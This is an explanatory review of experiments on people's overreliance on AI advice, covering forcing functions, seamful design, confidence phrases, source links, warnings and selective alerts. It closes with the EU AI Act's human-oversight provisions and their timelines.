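Someone who opens a chat window has noticed the AI at that moment, so the results for trick questions and film details are not direct evidence about tools that users stop noticing. They show people failing to question a source they have noticed, which also seems to be the problem with chatbots and search summaries in everyday life. The writing experiments are more relevant to unnoticed tools, but participants answered questions about the bias of the suggestions, not about their attention to the tool.

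Researchers are starting to measure awareness directly. In *Measuring human metacognition in GPT-assisted cognition*, Varghese and Sharma (2026) found no validated questionnaire on how people plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when they use GPT, so they developed one and tested it on students in India aged 18 to 25. A questionnaire can measure whether people believe they check an AI's answers, but it is less useful for detecting influence they don't notice, since a writer who thinks her biased assistant is balanced will report no problem.

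Most of the experiments were also short. Seven trick questions or six medical cases give people little time to become fluent with an unfamiliar tool or to develop the sensitivity that Naeem and Hauser describe. This matters less for chatbots, which many participants had probably used for years, than for a device such as the smart trolley or EarSpeak, which a person may need to use for months before she stops noticing it.

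The planted errors also differed from the ones in Wheeler's argument because they were frequent and mostly the kind of mistake a person might make. A closer test would let people use a tool for several months, introduce one strange error among hundreds of correct outputs, and ask them immediately afterwards what they had noticed. It would also need a group that did the same task without the tool, to find out how many of the errors came from the tool.

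## Do noticeable interfaces reduce the errors people take over?

Researchers can test an interface by giving everyone similar AI advice, some of it wrong, and changing only how people receive it. A fair test has to measure how often people follow wrong advice (overreliance), how often they don't follow right advice (underreliance), and how much time the interface takes. If it measured only overreliance, an interface so irritating that nobody used the AI would get a perfect score, even though people would lose all the right advice.

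### Showing the seams

Interface designers independently developed an idea similar to Wheeler's. In computing, a seam is a place where a system's limits show, such as the edge of a wireless network's coverage. Mark Weiser, who wanted good tools to be invisible, also spoke of "beautiful seams". In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Matthew Chalmers (not the philosopher David Chalmers) developed this into "seamful design", which shows people the limits that affect them so that they can work around those limits or even use them. For example, a phone's signal bars show when reception is weak, so the user can move to a window before making a call.

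Chalmers and his colleagues built a street game called Treasure around patchy wireless coverage. Players used handheld computers to collect virtual coins, often outside network coverage, and had to get back into range to bank them. A coverage map helped them plan. If the designers had hidden the gaps, players would have wondered why the game kept failing.

Seamful design shows users something about the AI, while friction slows or interrupts them so that they think. A mark beside the AI's least certain claim is seamful and may take hardly any time to read. A 30-second wait before the AI's answer is friction, and users learn nothing about the AI from it. Wheeler's road-sign model is more like the mark than the wait. Researchers have tested both seamful design and friction.

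### Answering first, or waiting

Some interfaces make people do something before they can use the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called these designs "cognitive forcing functions". The term comes from medicine, where a checklist or a pause can interrupt a doctor's quick judgement. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the right ingredient.

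With one interface, people made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then change their choice. With another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and with a third, they had to click a button to see it. Comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

When the AI overlooked the right ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64 per cent of the time if they saw it immediately and 48 per cent of the time with the forcing designs. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent. But people who worked without AI got 49 per cent right on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

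Accuracy across all the questions was almost the same with friction (57 per cent) as without it (56 per cent), so the gain on wrong suggestions probably came with a loss on right ones. A rough calculation from these averages puts accuracy when the suggestion was right at 72 per cent without friction and 67 per cent with it, which would be a modest rise in underreliance.

People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. If a company let its customers choose the interface, they could easily pick the one that misled them most.

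Friction also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy demanding thinking. Both those who enjoy it and those who don't got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI had missed it. On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, those who enjoy it improved from 2 to 11 per cent. The others went from 3 to 6 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

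The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a wait to an early answer. Waiting may be harder to tolerate in a chat. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) considered long delays but dropped them because they seemed punitive in short chat exchanges. They tested six other kinds of friction on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One chatbot asked users to draft their own answer before it replied. Another blurred its reply unless the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, which takes both hands and makes copying impractical.

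All six designs increased people's workload, the time they took and their sense that the writing was their own, but only some affected how much they remembered. Chen and Gero didn't plant errors, so we don't know whether these writers would have caught more of them. The participants' accounts suggest that friction helped when the effort went into forming or interpreting an answer, and hindered people when they were mainly struggling with the interface.

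Asking people to answer before they see an AI's advice can still leave a lot of overreliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had all 400 participants answer each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answer again, with a small bonus for correct answers. On difficult logic questions, half of the advice was wrong. When the wrong advice differed from a participant's first answer, the participant switched to it 56 per cent of the time.

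Bo and colleagues also tested three changes to the advice. One group saw a reminder to verify the information. Another saw words highlighted in red or pink where the model's uncertainty was high. A third group read an argument that supported the AI's answer without stating it. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where someone's first answer differed from the AI's.

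| Form of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer left unstated | 37% | 42% |

All three changes reduced overreliance, although the result for the reminder was borderline. With highlighting and with the unstated answer, people also rejected more right advice, but not by a statistically significant amount. Only the reminder clearly helped people tell right advice from wrong. They were 1.62 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice with the reminder, compared with 1.17 times without it. None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy.

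The same people also estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Leaving the AI's answer unstated backfired in this task. People had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many apparently decided it wasn't worth the effort. The share who didn't adjust their estimate at all towards helpful advice rose from 9 to 33 per cent. People given this kind of advice also spent nearly twice as long on it as people given plain advice, relative to the time they had taken over their first estimate.

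### "I'm not sure, but..."

An interface can make an AI's uncertainty noticeable by highlighting its doubtful words, but people disliked this in Bo and colleagues' experiment. It was the only change that lowered ratings of the advice's accuracy and the confidence it gave people, as well as its helpfulness. Highlighted advice also took significantly longer to read than plain advice.

Part of the difficulty is knowing what the colours mean. Bo and colleagues highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. But a model can split its probability between "roughly" and "about", which lowers the probability of each, and still give a high probability to a false date. The reader then sees a harmless word in red while the false date is left unmarked.

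A sentence expressing doubt is easier to understand, and it can greatly reduce how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96 per cent of those that began "I am certain it's". Reliance also differed between similar phrases, from 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" to 84 per cent for "I'm pretty confident it's", although few people could explain the difference between the two.

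*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and others. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." changed how much people trusted and relied on a language model, but their responses depended heavily on how the doubt was expressed.

Phrases such as "I'm not sure" help only if they appear before the answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot puts this phrase before 100 answers, of which 70 are right. If people rely on only four of these answers, they avoid nearly all 30 errors but also reject most of the 70 right answers. That does little harm if they look up the answers elsewhere, but a lot if they guess.

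In a much larger experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's response to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence indicator, information about sources or neither. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was. The effect disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the response was correct, which people often never learn outside an experiment. For medical questions, people were sceptical whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured people's opinions of the chatbot, so it can't show how many errors they would have acted on.

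The researchers also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from a source. One woman assumed that a very high figure meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A display meant to encourage checking would have made her less likely to check wrong answers shown with high confidence.

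### Links and explanations

A link lets users check the AI's answer against an outside source. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Before the researchers suggested follow-up prompts, people ended up agreeing with 9 of ChatGPT's 13 wrong initial answers. They rejected only 1 of the 34 right ones, so underreliance was rare.

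In one question, participants had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources, found the mistake and corrected it. Over the whole study, people gave a right answer after a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people looked at sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

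In a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues showed people answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of them wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when those answers came with links. The researchers had asked participants not to search for themselves, so the links mattered more than they would at home, where people can search. Warren and colleagues note that links in this research also made people more confident and seemed to make the model more credible, so a link can reassure someone who never opens it.

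Many people don't open links, as the figures for Google's search summaries showed. Warren and colleagues describe a fact-checking study in which people engaged more with evidence inside the page, for example behind a dropdown button. If a chatbot showed the relevant sentence from a drug trial beside its own claim, a reader could compare the two without leaving the conversation. She would still have to read both, and the people Warren and colleagues interviewed complained about the effort of checking sources.

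Asking the AI to explain its answer is less promising, because the explanation comes from the same system. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment on decisions about tutoring in which the AI's written reasoning increased overreliance and highlighting within the text had no notable effect. Subject knowledge again gave limited protection. When people saw only the AI's label, those with tutoring experience followed wrong labels 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for people recruited online.

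### Warnings and questions

A standing warning is the easiest way to draw attention to an AI's limits. Bo and colleagues' reminder added little or no time and was their most successful change on the logic questions, but it didn't clearly help people tell good advice from bad on the jars of beans. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomized trial that found, according to its title, that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. In the writing experiments described earlier, warnings didn't stop a biased assistant from shifting people's opinions. However, a warning about error rates did help people classify light and dark cells.

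Bo and colleagues' results fit the earlier suggestion that a warning works mainly when people can check the answer themselves. People can check an answer to a logic question by rereading the question, but they can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

A question can be more useful than a warning because it shows people what to examine. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about the plans that AI tools often produce before longer tasks. The 214 participants worked on writing tasks for which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, others had to work out how the result would differ if a key step changed, and a third group did both.

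A plan for summarising product reviews, for instance, might be to use the longest ones, on the assumption that they are the most informative. Someone who notices this can ask for a different method before she reads a polished summary based on the wrong reviews.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the what-if questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm, though participants thought they were more helpful. The design of the questions was the main influence on overreliance, while people's thinking style and familiarity with AI affected how likely they were to change their minds about the draft.

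This result is more favourable to Wheeler's view than the experiments with delays and hidden text. People had to engage with the AI's judgement and could still get on with the task. However, the questions suited a task that takes many minutes, and a shopper couldn't list the assumptions behind every green light on her trolley.

### What a prevented error costs

Whether friction is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In an invented example, someone receives 1,000 AI answers and normally catches 20 per cent of the wrong ones. A more noticeable interface raises this to 50 per cent, but adds 10 seconds per answer and leads her to reject 2 per cent of the right answers. The table compares the results for an AI that is wrong 3 per cent of the time and one that is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

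| For 1,000 answers | AI wrong 3% of the time | AI wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 200 |
| Extra errors caught | 9 | 60 |
| Extra time | 167 minutes | 167 minutes |
| Time per extra error caught | 18.5 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| Right answers wrongly rejected | 19 | 16 |

The interface is well worth using with the less accurate AI, but with the more accurate one, the user spends almost three hours to catch nine errors and loses 19 right answers.

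More generally, let e be the AI's error rate, c the increase in the share of errors that people catch with friction, and r the share of right answers that friction leads them to reject. The extra errors caught outnumber the right answers lost when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × r. If c is 0.3 and r is 0.02, this is true when the AI is wrong more than 6.25 per cent of the time. A designer who only had data from an experiment with many planted errors could therefore recommend an interface that makes people less accurate when they use an AI that is rarely wrong.

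The stakes can change whether the interface is worthwhile. Leaving time aside, it is worthwhile even at a 3 per cent error rate if accepting an error does more than about twice the harm of rejecting a right answer. Eighteen minutes is very little time to spend preventing a fatal dose of a drug, but far too much to spend preventing a wrongly rated snack. Rejecting a right answer may also do no harm beyond the time it takes to look the answer up.

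The invented numbers may overstate the benefit of friction. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed by 18 percentage points but increased the share of right advice they rejected by 14, a far worse trade-off than the table's 30 to 2. Those figures cover only cases where people's first answer differed from the advice, so they don't apply to all 1,000 answers, and the increase in rejections was uncertain. Still, they give no reason to assume that people will reject as few right answers as in the table.

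Making people wait can take a lot of time for each error it prevents, even when an AI is often wrong. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 suggestions were wrong, and a 30-second wait on every question adds up to 6 minutes. If the wait improved accuracy on those three questions by 19 percentage points, the average for the forcing designs, people waited more than 10 minutes for each additional right answer. With an AI that was wrong 3 per cent of the time, the figure would be almost an hour and a half.

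### Alerts for doubtful answers

An interface could interrupt people only when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls for friction "at critical decision points", along with honest estimates of uncertainty. Interrupting people less often could save a lot of time. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that the AI flags 50 answers as doubtful, including 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Each flag takes 10 seconds of the user's time and has the same effect on the user as before.

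| For 1,000 answers, 30 of them wrong | Friction on every answer | 50 flags, 15 on wrong answers | 50 flags placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra errors caught | 9 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Extra time | 167 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time per extra error caught | 18.5 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 18.5 minutes |
| Right answers wrongly rejected | 19 | Fewer than 1 | About 1 |

Good flags catch half as many errors as constant friction, but they take a twentieth of the time and lose almost no right answers. Random flags are no more efficient than constant friction, so the whole advantage comes from the AI's ability to identify its own doubtful answers.

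Alerts based on an AI's confidence need that confidence to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires confidence to match accuracy on average. An AI that is right 97 per cent of the time and attaches "97 per cent confident" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures are useless for alerts because they are the same for right and wrong answers. Developers would have to check that confidence is lower for wrong answers in each subject where people use the AI, and again after updates.

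Strange errors are especially hard to flag because a network can assign high confidence to a label that no person would choose. If the trolley's network gives a cereal bar a green light with high confidence, no alert appears. The shopper may even do worse than she would without alerts if she has learned to treat their absence as approval. In the second column of the table, 15 wrong answers have no flag, and someone who normally catches 20 per cent of errors would catch three of them. If she relaxed and caught half as many, the benefit of the flags would fall from 4.5 errors to 3.

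In an early test by Buçinca and colleagues, one comparison group saw a notice with the AI's confidence only when the AI was unsure of its suggestion. This group showed no statistically significant improvement over people who saw the explanation alone. The notice gave people a reason to hesitate, but it didn't make them think before they saw the AI's suggestion.

An interface could also respond to what the user is doing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a study of 77 people who used a language model containing planted misinformation. Those who overrelied on it often copied whole paragraphs and skipped understanding the task. If someone pastes in a long paragraph seconds after the AI produces it, a writing tool could ask them to confirm its main claim. This wouldn't require the AI to detect its own mistake, but it would also interrupt people who read quickly or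 had already checked.

Another possible advantage of selective alerts is that people keep noticing them. Bo and colleagues warn that users could learn to ignore a constant disclaimer (alarm fatigue) and suggest displaying one only when errors are particularly likely. Their experiment was too short to test this, since half of the participants finished in under ten minutes. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes on average. Chen and Gero call for longer studies in more natural settings. These experiments don't show whether any of the designs would still work after a year of daily use, by which time Wheeler expects a tool to have disappeared from notice.

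### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes certain sensitive uses and safety-related products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

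The Act doesn't say what kind of interface would achieve this. Measures have to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, which allows either constant friction or selective alerts. A provider might try to comply with a training course or a line of text at the bottom of the screen. But someone who knows that people overrely on AI can still accept a wrong diagnosis from it.

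Another part of Article 14 comes closer to what Naeem and Hauser want. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and disregard or reverse its output. The law adds the most friction to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately, although there are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

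*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. An official with 200 cases to decide in a day may follow the system's recommendations because she has no time to do anything else. The provider can add a clear warning and an override button, but only her employer can reduce her caseload.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Wheeler's trolley would probably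 never have to comply, because recommending snacks isn't a listed high-risk use.
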